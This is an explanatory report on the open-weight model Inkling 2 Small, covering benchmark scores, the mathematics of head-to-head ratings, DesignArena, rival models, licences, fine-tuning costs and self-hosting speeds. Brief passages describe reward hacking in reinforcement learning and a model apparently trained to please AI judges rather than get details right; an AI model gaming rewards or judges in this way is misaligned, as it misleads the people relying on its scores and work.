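Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort scores higher than Inkling 2 Small and costs less. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores 24 points higher for nine cents more, and GPT-6 Luna scores within three points of it for about an eighth of the cost. Sonnet's $10.02 is an odd comparison because the much stronger Opus 5.5 costs almost the same at maximum effort ($10.04). A customer who cares only about hosted price and general ability has better options than Inkling 2 Small. The case for the model depends more on what customers can do with the weights, including running it on their own hardware at a different cost.

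### Effort levels and the limits of an average

Artificial Analysis labels most rivals with an effort level but gives none for Inkling 2 Small. Its 150,000 output tokens per task suggest a high setting. Effort can affect a score more than the choice of model does. Opus 5.5, for example, scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum.

In July, the first-generation Inkling-Small used about 24,000 output tokens per task on the old index, roughly half as many as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had the same score. Inkling 2 Small now uses about 50% more tokens than Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has the same score. The length penalty in Inkling 2 Small's reinforcement learning evidently didn't keep its output short on long tasks. Generating the output for an average task takes nearly six times as much computation as it did with Inkling-Small.

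Inkling 2 Small and Gemini 3.8 Flash both score 31 on Artificial Analysis's index, but Inkling 2 Small earns 2.4 more points on AA-Briefcase, and Gemini makes up the difference on other tests. Based on the separate results, someone choosing a model for business memos would pick a different one from someone choosing a model for physics.

Raschka (2026) splits index scores into their four areas, each on a scale of 0 to 100. Applying the same method to Inkling 2 Small gives at least 40 for office work, about 40 for general knowledge, 20 for coding and between 16 and 22 for science. Office work and general knowledge therefore contribute more to its total than the coding results that lead the developer's announcement. Because the tests differ in difficulty, the scores don't prove that the model is twice as good at office work as at coding.

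The index also consists mainly of English text, with images in a few tests and no speech. Inkling 2 Small's lack of audio input therefore doesn't lower its score, and the index doesn't measure whether the model's new tokenizer makes it slower or more expensive in Korean.

Thinking Machines Lab's scores for DeepSeek's model also match those of Artificial Analysis. The developer's table lists 28.5 percent on FrontierCode and 12.9 percent on Terminal-Bench-Science, and the index lists 28 and 13. Artificial Analysis makes three attempts at each science task, and every score in the developer's row is consistent with that. Thinking Machines Lab probably copied these rows from Artificial Analysis. If so, they are fair comparisons made in one harness, but the matching scores don't independently confirm the results.

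Vals AI also tested the model, but its article is about the model's written reasoning, so it doesn't provide a second confirmation. The Intelligence Index doesn't include the tests behind the developer's highest coding scores, such as 86.3 percent on the hard part of SWE-Bench Pro, so it neither supports nor contradicts those scores.

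## Head-to-head ratings, including DesignArena

Testers use head-to-head ratings for qualities that a program can't check, such as whether a web page looks good or a board memo is persuasive. They show a judge, either a person or another AI model, two models' attempts at the same task and ask which is better. After many comparisons, a formula turns the wins and losses into one rating per model.

### From wins to ratings

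Most of these rankings use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The difference d between two ratings gives the share of comparisons that the higher-rated model should win:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the time. A model with a 55-point lead should win about 58 percent of the time, because 1/(1 + 10^(−55/400)) is about 0.58, and one with a 615-point lead should win about 97 percent. Inkling 2 Small has leads of both sizes in the results below.

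Only the differences between ratings matter, because adding 100 points to every rating would leave all the win rates unchanged. Testers therefore fix the scale by assigning one model a set rating, and ratings from two different leaderboards can't be compared. The formula also leaves out the margin of victory, so a model whose memos are slightly better on every task wins every comparison and gets an enormous lead.

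In chess, Elo ratings change after each game. The winner gains K × (1 − expected win rate) points and the loser loses the same number, where K is a setting the organizer chooses. With K at 32, a favourite expected to win 58 percent of the time gains about 13 points for a win and drops about 19 for a loss. The final ratings therefore depend on K and on the order of the games. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on a study in which Elo rankings of AI models depended heavily on how users configured the system.

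The study suggests the Bradley-Terry model for large datasets in which every AI has about the same number of comparisons. Bradley-Terry has no such setting and fits all the results at once. Each AI has a strength s, and the chance that A beats B is s_A / (s_A + s_B). Taking 400 × log₁₀(s) as the rating gives exactly the Elo formula above, so most leaderboards still call these Elo ratings.

To find the strengths, the usual method starts every model at 1 and repeats this update until the numbers stop changing:

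new sᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ (nᵢⱼ / (sᵢ + sⱼ))

Here Wᵢ is the number of wins for model i, and nᵢⱼ is the number of times it faced model j. If A has won 60 of 100 comparisons with B, the sum is 100/2, or 50, so A's strength becomes 60/50 = 1.2 and B's becomes 40/50 = 0.8. These strengths give A a 60 percent chance of winning, which matches its record, and a 70-point lead.

### How DesignArena works

DesignArena, also written Design Arena, is a website where members of the public compare AI-made designs. According to Design Arena's *Methodology*, a visitor types a request, such as a landing page for a bakery, and the site sends it to four randomly chosen models. The visitor sees two of the results side by side without the models' names and picks one, then does the same for the other two. The two winners then face each other, as do the two losers. A fifth comparison breaks the tie between the two models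 that have one win and one loss each.

Each of the five choices counts as one vote, and all votes have equal weight. Design Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which it adopted in October 2025 after finding an oversight in its earlier Elo ranking.

A model doesn't appear in the main charts until it has 50 comparisons, and the site labels its rating preliminary until it has about 200. Even with 200 comparisons, a model that wins about half of them has a 95 percent margin of error on its win rate of 1.96 × √(0.25/200), or 6.9 percentage points, which is equivalent to 48 Elo points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because one visitor casts up to five votes on the same four designs, and those votes aren't independent.

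DesignArena keeps a separate ranking for each kind of work. Rozier (2026), in *Web design*, counts 23 rankings, covering websites, games, mobile apps, 3D, art and office work. Inkling 2 Small's rating, rank and number of votes are unconfirmed for all of them.

The first Inkling had a rating of 1257 on the Agentic Web Dev board in July 2026, according to Thinking Machines Lab. Claude Sonnet 5 led with 1333, so voters would have preferred its web apps to Inkling's about 61 percent of the time. GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, was 18 points ahead of Inkling, which gives it an expected win rate of under 53 percent against Inkling. With a margin of 48 points, 11 of the 17 other models in the company's list would have been too close to Inkling to separate. The first Inkling is older and larger than Inkling 2 Small and was trained differently, so its rating can't be used as a rating for Inkling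 2 Small.

DesignArena has commercial ties to the companies it ranks. The investment-research firm Sacra estimates in *Design Arena* that the site reached $60 million in annualized revenue in July 2026, mostly from AI laboratories, which pay for private evaluations and data on voters' preferences. Selling private evaluations creates the same possible conflict of interest as at Artificial Analysis. Selling preference data is also a problem because a laboratory can use it to train a model to suit these voters' tastes, which would raise the model's rating more than its usefulness to other people.

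### Three rated tests from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis published ratings for Inkling 2 Small on three of its own tests. AA-Briefcase covers business documents, AA-3D covers interactive 3D scenes, and Code2Video-AA covers short product and brand videos made with code. The last column below shows the result of applying the Elo formula to each difference in ratings.

| Test | Inkling 2 Small | Opponent | Opponent's rating | Expected win rate for Inkling 2 Small |
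|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 1527 | Inkling-Small | 912 | 97% |
| AA-Briefcase | 1527 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | 1203 | 87% |
| AA-Briefcase | 1527 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 1439 | 62% |
| AA-3D | 1021 | Inkling (xhigh) | 583 | 93% |
| AA-3D | 1021 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 966 | 58% |
| AA-3D | 1021 | Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 1033 | 48% |
| Code2Video-AA | 1020 | Inkling (xhigh) | 467 | 96% |
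| Code2Video-AA | 1020 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 899 | 67% |
| Code2Video-AA | 1020 | Qwen3.8 Max (xhigh) | 1021 | 50% |

AA-Briefcase and Code2Video-AA use different scales, so the 1527 doesn't mean that Inkling 2 Small is better at memos than at videos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is rated 1000 on both, but at medium effort on AA-Briefcase and at a higher effort setting on Code2Video-AA.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, one of three AI models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.8 Flash) judges each head-to-head comparison in AA-Briefcase. The judge answers two separate questions, about the quality of the analysis and how professional the document looks. The third part of the rating comes from the checklist of requirements, which Artificial Analysis converts into simulated matches between models.

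The rating method also allows for judges who make mistakes. In its standard version, Crowd-BT, a judge sometimes reports the opposite of the true result. If that happened in one comparison out of ten, a model with a 97 percent chance of producing the better document would win only about 88 percent of the votes. The win rates in the table for AA-Briefcase are therefore approximate.

Inkling 2 Small is rated 1634 for analysis and 1564 for presentation, both higher than its combined rating of 1527. If all three parts use the same scale, the combined rating must have been lowered by its results on the checklist, which tests whether the document used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Compared with other models, Inkling 2 Small seems better at producing work that judges like than at getting the details right.

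Its training may have contributed to this, because Thinking Machines Lab used model judges to score documents during reinforcement learning. Inkling 2 Small was therefore trained extensively to produce documents that the same general kind of judge rates highly. Human readers might rate its memos lower. In a separate legal test, Artificial Analysis checked whether a panel of three AI judges favoured models from their own families and found minimal bias, but that check would not detect a preference that all AI judges share.

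The 88-point lead over Claude Sonnet 5.5 is probably too large to be noise in the voting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* reports margins of error of about ±10 points for the 15 highest-rated entries, though Inkling 2 Small is not among them. Sonnet 5.5's effort setting affects the comparison more than voting noise does. At maximum effort, Sonnet 5.5 leads the ranking with 1811 and should beat Inkling 2 Small about 84 percent of the time.

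For Code2Video-AA, each model gets 114 design briefs and writes one web-based animation for each, without using tools or seeing the result. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the only judge, compares two finished videos on five qualities, including how engaging they are and how well they follow the brief. The rating is the average over the five.

With only one judge, bias toward the judge's own model family is a greater concern here, but that bias would help Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Inkling 2 Small beats by 121 points. The 553-point gain over the first Inkling is harder to interpret. A video that fails to render loses every comparison with one that renders, so the older model's score of 467 may partly reflect broken files. The published margins of error on this test cover only the choice of comparisons, not how much results might vary between attempts, and each model had only one attempt per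 brief.

For AA-3D, a model works as an agent to build a scene with three.js, a programming library for 3D graphics in web browsers. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* attributes the ratings to "blind pairwise votes", but it is unconfirmed whether people or AI models cast the votes. The company uses both kinds of judge elsewhere. According to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*, its rankings of video generators use votes by "validated private evaluators" and exclude votes from the public.

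### What sways a vote

Hiding the models' names prevents voters from favouring a famous brand, but voters still respond to features that have little to do with quality. *3D Arena* (2025) analysed 123,243 votes from 8,096 people on 3D objects that AI models had generated from images, and found that voters favoured certain features of visual presentation. Those features may be what matters for a decorative object, but an object that will be animated or printed also needs sound geometry, and an attractive surface can hide flaws in it.

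In chatbot rankings, a model could also gain votes by writing more headings and bullet points. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking that adjusts for formatting, response length and loading time. DesignArena counts every vote equally, with no filtering or editorial adjustment.

Voters also judge what they can see in a short time. Suppose two models each build a hotel booking page. The first page has better photographs and smoother animation, but it lets two guests book the same room. The second is plain and handles bookings correctly. A visitor who compares them for a minute will probably choose the first, because the fault appears only when two people book at once. The visitor also has little reason to notice that the code repeats the price calculation in six places, which will make the tax rate harder to change later.

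AA-Briefcase includes a checklist partly for this reason. Artificial Analysis says in *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) that combining the checklist with head-to-head ratings exposes work that looks polished but is wrong or poorly reasoned. When the test launched in June, Claude Fable 5 had the highest rating but satisfied every requirement on only 3 percent of the tasks. Similarly, Inkling 2 Small should beat Inkling-Small 97 percent of the time, but it fails half of the individual checks.

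### Ratings and pass-or-fail scores

The ratings and the coding scores both show that Inkling 2 Small is far better than the first generation, but they differ on how it compares with Claude Sonnet 5.5. At medium effort, Sonnet is behind on AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode but ahead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis also places Sonnet ahead on AA-3D and Code2Video-AA. Each model wins at least one test of visual quality and at least one of engineering.

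Among the coding tests, Vibe Code Bench is closest to what DesignArena's web voters see. Its automated checks would catch a button that doesn't work, which a voter might miss, but they wouldn't penalize an ugly page. A DesignArena rating would add voters' judgment of how the page looks.

Neither of these is strong evidence of maintainability. FrontierCode is better evidence because its standard is what a project's maintainers would accept. A team that plans to maintain what the model builds should give more weight to the model's 25 percent on FrontierCode than to any of the ratings.

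## The claim to be the strongest open-weight model outside China

On 5 November 2026, Artificial Analysis wrote that, "based on current rankings", Inkling 2 Small would have the highest score of any open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released. This is narrower than calling it the strongest such model, because it covers only the score on a single index. The claim also depended on a release that was still about six days away, and a newer model could score higher.

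Until Inkling 2 Small was released, the strongest open-weight model from outside China was Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. On 9 November, Maier (2026) correctly called it the strongest in the review *Le Chonk on the Scales*.

Artificial Analysis doesn't always treat pending weights this strictly. In late October, it named Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI, the top open-weight model while noting that the weights were not yet out. By that standard, Inkling 2 Small would have been the strongest open-weight model outside China on launch day.

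### Scores on version 5 of the index

The table uses only version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's October announcement, its articles on the Inkling models, and two of its ranking pages, *Comparison of Open Source Models* and *Thinking Machines*.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic, US | Closed | 58 |
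| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Unreleased on 27 October | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | Anthropic, US | Closed | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek, China | Released | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Released | 32 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines Lab, US | About 11 November | 31 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | Released | 30 |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | InclusionAI, China | Released | 30 |
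| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 29 October | 26 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | Released | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 20 November | 20 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab, US | 15 July | 12 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | Released | Below 31 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | Released | Below 31 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1 December | Unconfirmed |

The exact scores of Muse Spark Open and Nemotron 3 Ultra are unconfirmed, but both models were out by 5 November, so Artificial Analysis's statement implies that they scored below 31. They probably scored 26 or less, because Mistral's model card, according to Maier, describes Large 4, which scored 26, as the best open-weight model from the West.

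Inkling 2 Small's lead over Mistral Large 4 is too large to be chance. The unrounded scores are 30.6 and 26.0, a difference of 4.6 points. The margin of error on one score is at most about 2.3 points, not counting the office-work test AA-Briefcase. The margin on a difference between two such scores is √2 times that, or 3.3 points. By the same measure, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's one-point lead over Inkling 2 Small could be chance, but Kimi K3.1 Pro's 15-point lead could not.

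Inkling 2 Small's lead over Mistral Large 4 comes mostly from areas other than coding. Raschka breaks Mistral Large 4's index score into four equally weighted parts, each out of 100: 40.6 for office work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general knowledge. Inkling 2 Small scores about 20 for coding and 40 for general knowledge. Coding accounts for only about 0.4 points of the 4.6-point lead and general knowledge for about 2.1, with the rest divided between science and office work.

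The best closed models are much further ahead. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Inkling 2 Small by 27 points, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook Opus a day after the October announcement. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a further small gain for Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, which scores 22 points below Opus, beat every open-weight model whose weights were available in October.

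### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and office work, on 1 December. Its score on the Intelligence Index is unconfirmed, but Amazon (2026) published launch results for four of the index's nine tests. Those four carry 45 percent of the index's weight, which is enough for a rough estimate.

| Test | Weight | Ergo | Inkling 2 Small | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
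| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | 15% | 1615 | 1527 | 1347 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 70.0% | 45.6% | 57.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 46.2% | 12.9% | 30.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 21.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% |
| Index points from these tests | 45% | 19.7 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

Ergo needs 10.9 points from the other five tests to pass Inkling 2 Small's 30.6, which means averaging about 20 percent on them. Mistral Large 4 averages about 24 percent on those tests. Ergo's total would be about 33 if it only matched Mistral on them, and between 38 and 39 if it matched Inkling 2 Small.

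The first two rows come from independent leaderboards, but Amazon ran the two Terminal-Bench tests itself. Its results for Kimi K3.1 Pro on those tests, 63.3 and 35.7 percent, are close to the 67 and 34 percent that Artificial Analysis found, so its setup doesn't look unusual. Ergo's two Terminal-Bench scores would have to fall by about 30 percent to bring the lower estimate down to Inkling 2 Small's level. Ergo is therefore very probably now the strongest open-weight model outside China, a position Inkling 2 Small held for about three weeks.

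Amazon's other results also favour Ergo, which beats Inkling 2 Small on 11 of the 12 tests in the table and loses only on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, by 86.2 to 88.4. Three of the 12 are Amazon's private tests. On the main one, which covers software engineering, Ergo solves 65.4 percent of the tasks and Inkling 2 Small 51.3 percent. Amazon kept the data for these tests out of training, but it drew the tasks from its own businesses, so a model it built for that kind of work may have an advantage. Scores on public tests also depend on the setup. Amazon measured 67.3 percent for Inkling 2 Small on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, while Thinking Machines Lab reports 72.1.

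Ergo and Inkling 2 Small are almost tied on the Agent Arena Index, a separate ranking of models on multistep tasks. *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Ergo leads by four points. If the index uses the Elo scale, Ergo should win 50.6 percent of comparisons between the two. The article adds that Inkling 2 Small remains stronger in general chat.

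### Mistral Large 4 on other measures

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company released the weights on Hugging Face after three more weeks of training. Mistral called the result the best open-weight model for coding, partly because it scored 19.7 percent on FrontierCode, just above the 19.3 percent Mistral listed for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Artificial Analysis had already measured 28 percent for the October version of DeepSeek's model, and it measured 25 percent for Inkling 2 Small a week later.

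Amazon's table helps check the ranking of Inkling 2 Small and Mistral Large 4, because Amazon competes with both developers and has no obvious reason to favour either. Each model leads on six tests. Inkling 2 Small leads on AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA and four software engineering tests, including DeepSWE (67.3 percent to 59.1). Mistral Large 4 leads on command-line work and office automation, and narrowly on some of the hardest tests. Its lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (30.1 percent to 12.9) is the widest gap between them on any public coding test in the table. A team that wants an agent to administer servers could reasonably choose Mistral's model despite its lower index score.

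The order is much clearer for the other two American models. Inkling 2 Small beats Muse Spark Open on every test except AutomationBench-AA, and Nemotron 3 Ultra on all 12. Nemotron 3 Ultra is older, and when it came out in June, Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) ranked it first among American open-weight models, with 47.7 on an earlier version of the index. In Amazon's test, Nemotron 3 Ultra solved none of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tasks.

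### Size, price and licence

Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters, far fewer than either of its closest rivals. Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion and uses 49 billion of them per token, according to Maier, so it needs almost twice as much memory as Inkling 2 Small and nearly three times as much arithmetic per token. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Someone with enough hardware to run Inkling 2 Small may be unable to run the other two at the same precision, so it could still be their best choice from outside China.

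Inkling 2 Small is also cheaper per token. Thinking Machines Lab's service charges $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.00 per million output tokens, compared with Mistral's $0.70 and $2.10. The saving per task may be smaller, because Inkling 2 Small produces long outputs. It averages 28.5 minutes per task in the index, compared with 10.7 for the first Inkling. Artificial Analysis' average price for GLM-5.3, the Chinese model one point ahead, is $0.90 per million tokens, five times its average for Inkling 2 Small.

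The licences differ more than the label "open-weight" suggests. Inkling 2 Small's Apache 2.0 licence lets any company sell access to the model. Mistral licenses Large 4 under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence, and Maier notes that a company offering the model as a service needs a separate commercial agreement with Mistral. Artificial Analysis lists at least five companies that host Inkling 2 Small, including DeepInfra, Nebius and Together AI, but only Mistral for Large 4. Customers of Inkling 2 Small can therefore change supplier without changing model. Amazon describes Ergo as "fully open-weights", while The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) mentions trade-offs in Ergo's licence. The exact terms of that licence are unconfirmed.

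### Training on the output of Chinese models

"Developed outside China" refers to the developer's location, not the source of the training data. Thinking Machines Lab trained both generations of Inkling partly on the output of Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as Raschka reports for the first generation and 智东西 for the second.

Thinking Machines Lab ran its own pre-training and used no weights from Kimi, so Inkling 2 Small is not a modified Kimi. But a model trained on another model's worked examples can pick up that model's habits, including mistakes and slanted answers that the developer's filters miss. How much Inkling 2 Small picked up is unknown, because the company has not said how many of the examples came from Kimi K3, nor has it tested a version trained without them.

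Whether the Kimi data matters depends on the buyer's reason for avoiding Chinese models. A buyer who worries that a Chinese developer might change its licence or stop publishing can use Inkling 2 Small without concern, since its weights are already published under an American company's licence. A buyer who worries about political bias or deliberately planted behaviour has to test the model for it, because knowing where the developer is based is not enough. For someone who wants the United States to be able to build such models without Chinese help, Inkling 2 Small is only a partial success.

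Mistral makes a stronger claim about origin, saying that it trained Large 4 from scratch on European infrastructure, "with clear lineage from inception to release". That wording suggests fewer outside inputs, but doesn't explicitly rule out training on other models' output.

### Why the category matters, and a reason to doubt it

Open-weight models from outside China are treated as a separate category because Chinese companies dominate open-weight AI. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the ten highest-scoring open-weight models all came from China. The best two from elsewhere were Google's Gemma 4 31B and an earlier Nemotron.

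American companies use the Chinese models widely. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) covers a 20 November report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The chairs found that startups and large firms, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, capable and easy to customize. They called this a security risk that would take years to undo, and recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models. If Congress or federal agencies follow that advice, contractors who need downloadable weights will have a short list of models to choose from, with Inkling 2 Small near the top.

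Mistral is targeting a similar market. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes Mistral's pitch to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI. These businesses need weights they can keep, and European buyers may also see an American supplier as a risk.

Maier is sceptical of the category as a measure of quality. Mistral claims that Large 4 outperforms every open-weight model from the US or Europe, and Maier points out that this claim leaves out the strongest open models, which are Chinese. The same objection applies to Inkling 2 Small, which was behind two Chinese open-weight models on the day Artificial Analysis made its statement. Maier also observes that whoever runs the weights decides where the data goes. An American firm can run GLM-5.3 on its own servers without sending anything to China, which removes one of the most obvious security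 concerns. Self-hosting does not remove the risk of hidden flaws in the model, or help a contractor whose customer forbids Chinese models altogether.

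## What users can do with the model and what they report

Users can access Inkling 2 Small through several companies that charge by the token, train it further on Tinker, or run it on their own machines. The most reliable user reports so far are measurements of speed, memory use and token counts, which help with planning and budgets but don't show how good the model's output is.

### Fine-tuning on Tinker

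A Tinker customer writes a Python program that runs on an ordinary computer, while the model runs on Thinking Machines Lab's chips. The program sends Tinker a batch of examples. Tinker runs the model on them, measures how far its predictions are from the right answers, and calculates how to adjust the trainable numbers to reduce the error. The program then sends a command to make the adjustment, followed by the next batch. Tinker divides the work among the chips and recovers from hardware failures. The customer decides what data to use, how to measure error and when to stop.

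Customers can also test the model while they train it. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Tinker gained a tool for this when it opened to everyone in December 2025. A law firm training the model to summarize contracts could test it on ten contracts left out of training after every few hundred batches, and stop training if the summaries get worse.

The same loop works for reinforcement learning. The customer's program gives the model a task, scores the attempt with its own code, and trains the model on the result. The customer then has the same reward hacking problem that Thinking Machines Lab had, because a poorly written scoring program will reward careless or dishonest work.

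Tinker uses LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers than ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, and the usual methods keep several extra numbers in memory for each one. At a common rule of thumb of 16 bytes per parameter, Inkling 2 Small would need about 9.5 terabytes. LoRA instead leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds the product of two small matrices:

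W′ = W + s × BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is small, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only B and A. B normally starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before this training.

For example, suppose W is a three-by-three matrix and the rank is 1. If B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (0, 1, 1), their product has the rows (0, 1, 1), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 0). Six trained numbers determine all nine entries, but every row is a multiple of A, which rules out many possible changes to W.

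The reduction is much greater for large matrices. The first Inkling's vectors have 6,144 entries, and a 6,144 × 6,144 matrix has 37.7 million numbers. At rank 32, B and A together have 2 × 6,144 × 32 = 393,216 numbers, about 1 percent as many.

LoRA also lets several teams share one copy of the original model, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explained when Tinker launched. Each team needs only its own B and A matrices, so a service can keep one copy of Inkling 2 Small loaded for many customers. This makes it practical to charge customers by the token instead of renting each one a set of chips.

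The small size of B and A also limits how much they can store. LoRA suits a house style, a document format or a narrow skill. A customer who wants to add a very large amount of new knowledge may have to change the original weights, which takes much more hardware.

Now that Thinking Machines Lab has released the weights, customers can also download what they train on Tinker and run it elsewhere.

### What a training job costs

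*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) explains that Tinker charges separately for reading text (prefill), generating it (sampling) and training on it. TrustList gives these rates for Inkling 2 Small from Tinker's price list. The input and output rates match those Artificial Analysis used to calculate the cost of a benchmark task.

| Per million tokens | 64K context | 256K context |
|---|---|---|
| Training | $1.50 | $3.00 |
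| New input | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Cached input | $0.03 | $0.03 |
| Output | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Suppose the law firm has 5,000 contracts with approved summaries, averaging 5,000 tokens each. Two passes over them use 50 million training tokens, which cost $75 at the shorter context length or $150 at the longer one. Paying the lawyers to check the summaries would cost far more than the training.

Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to generate its own attempts. For 10,000 attempts, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 4,000-token answer, processing the prompts costs $3, generating the answers $40 and training $75, for a total of $118.

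Agentic tasks are much more expensive. A coding attempt might take 100 steps and end with a transcript of 200,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 50,000. The new input costs about $0.05, the output $0.05, and the 9.9 million tokens of cached input $0.30. Training on the transcript costs another $0.60 at the longer context length. The total is about $1 per attempt, or $10,000 for 10,000 attempts.

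Huynh finds Tinker cheap for short bursts of experiments and for large Mixture-of-Experts models, but two to four times as expensive as rented chips for small models. The article appeared on the blog of Beam, a cloud company that competes for this work, so its favourable judgment of Tinker for large models is more credible than it would be from Thinking Machines Lab. A customer who rents chips for Inkling 2 Small must pay for enough memory to hold the whole model, even when nothing is running.

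Park found that Korean text takes about 31 percent more tokens than it did with Inkling-Small, and calculated how this changes costs on Tinker. Reading and generating Korean through the training service is still cheaper than with Inkling-Small, but training on Korean text is more expensive, as is using the separate service for running the model without training it. A Korean dataset of 50 million tokens on the older model would be about 65 million on Inkling 2 Small, and training on it at the shorter context length would cost $98 instead of $75.

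### Renting the model from other hosts

By 13 November, at least five other companies were selling access to Inkling 2 Small. ModelIndex.ai's *Inkling 2 Small API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists their prices per million tokens. The last column shows what the 100-step coding job above would cost at those prices, excluding training.

| Host | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the coding job |
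|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Intellect | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.50 | $0.34 |
| Modal | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.00 | $0.39 |
| Together AI | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.00 | $0.39 |
| Nebius | $0.30 | $0.06 | $1.00 | $0.69 |
| Cloudflare | $0.30 | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.09 |

An agent rereads its transcript so often that the price of cached input matters more than the prices of new input and output, the two that hosts usually advertise. Prime Intellect charges half as much as the others for new input and output, but this job would cost only about 12 percent less there than on Modal or Together AI. Cloudflare charges the same as Modal for new input and output, but the job costs nearly three times as much there. For single questions with no long history, Prime Intellect costs about half as much as the others.

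All five hosts offer a context of about 1.05 million tokens, four times the longer option on Tinker. Prime Intellect, Modal and Nebius list a four-bit version of the model. Thinking Machines Lab trained the model in a four-bit format, so this version is not a lower-quality substitute. Cloudflare and Together AI list no format, so a buyer who wants identical behaviour from two hosts would have to test for it.

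A company can also rent dedicated chips. Hugging Face's *Inference Endpoints* offers the compressed version of the first Inkling on eight Nvidia H200 chips for $40 an hour. Each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so four should be enough for Inkling 2 Small, which would cost $20 an hour at the same rate. The same $20 would buy about 51 of the coding jobs from Modal or Together AI. Dedicated chips therefore make sense mainly for privacy or control, unless the company runs more than that many jobs every hour of the day.

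### Running it on one's own hardware

Park lists only an eight-bit format and the four-bit NVFP4 format for Inkling 2 Small. Inkling-Small also came in 16 bits, a format in which Inkling 2 Small's 594 billion parameters would take up about 1.2 terabytes. At 4 bits each, they would take up about 300 gigabytes, but the NVFP4 file is about 393 gigabytes. Running the model takes additional memory for the software and for the keys and values of the text in use.

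That is too much for any ordinary graphics card, but enthusiasts have run the model on desktop machines with an unusually large amount of memory. RigBase had collected 13 measurements by 24 November, including results from Apple's Mac Studio and Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory. Several DGX Sparks can be linked to run one model.

| Machine | Total memory | Version of the model | Tokens per second |
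|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio M3 Ultra | 512 GB | Four-bit community conversion | 31.6 |
| Four DGX Sparks | 512 GB | Official NVFP4 | 30.2, or 24.2 after a 4,000-token prompt |
| Four DGX Sparks with Nvidia's Hyperflare software | 512 GB | Repacked NVFP4, 344 GB | Between 21.7 and 24.5, with up to 128,000 tokens of context |
| Two DGX Sparks | 256 GB | About 2.55 bits per expert parameter, 199 GB | 24.8, or 20.1 at 127,000 tokens |

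These speeds depend on the model's sparsity. To generate a token, the machine has to read every active parameter from memory. The M3 Ultra can read about 819 gigabytes per second, so a dense four-bit model with 594 billion parameters could produce fewer than three tokens per second on it. Inkling 2 Small uses only 17 billion parameters for each token. Some of the setups, including the Mac's, also use a drafter to predict several tokens ahead. The fastest result without a drafter is 30.2 tokens per second.

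Thirty tokens per second is faster than most people read, so it is fine for conversation but slow for an agent. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Inkling 2 Small wrote about 150,000 tokens per task, and the average task took 28.5 minutes. At 30 tokens per second, the output alone would take 83 minutes.

Long prompts add a further delay. The Mac processes about 484 prompt tokens per second, so it would need almost three and a half minutes to process 100,000 tokens for the first time. Four DGX Sparks process about 1,550 per second and would need a little over a minute.

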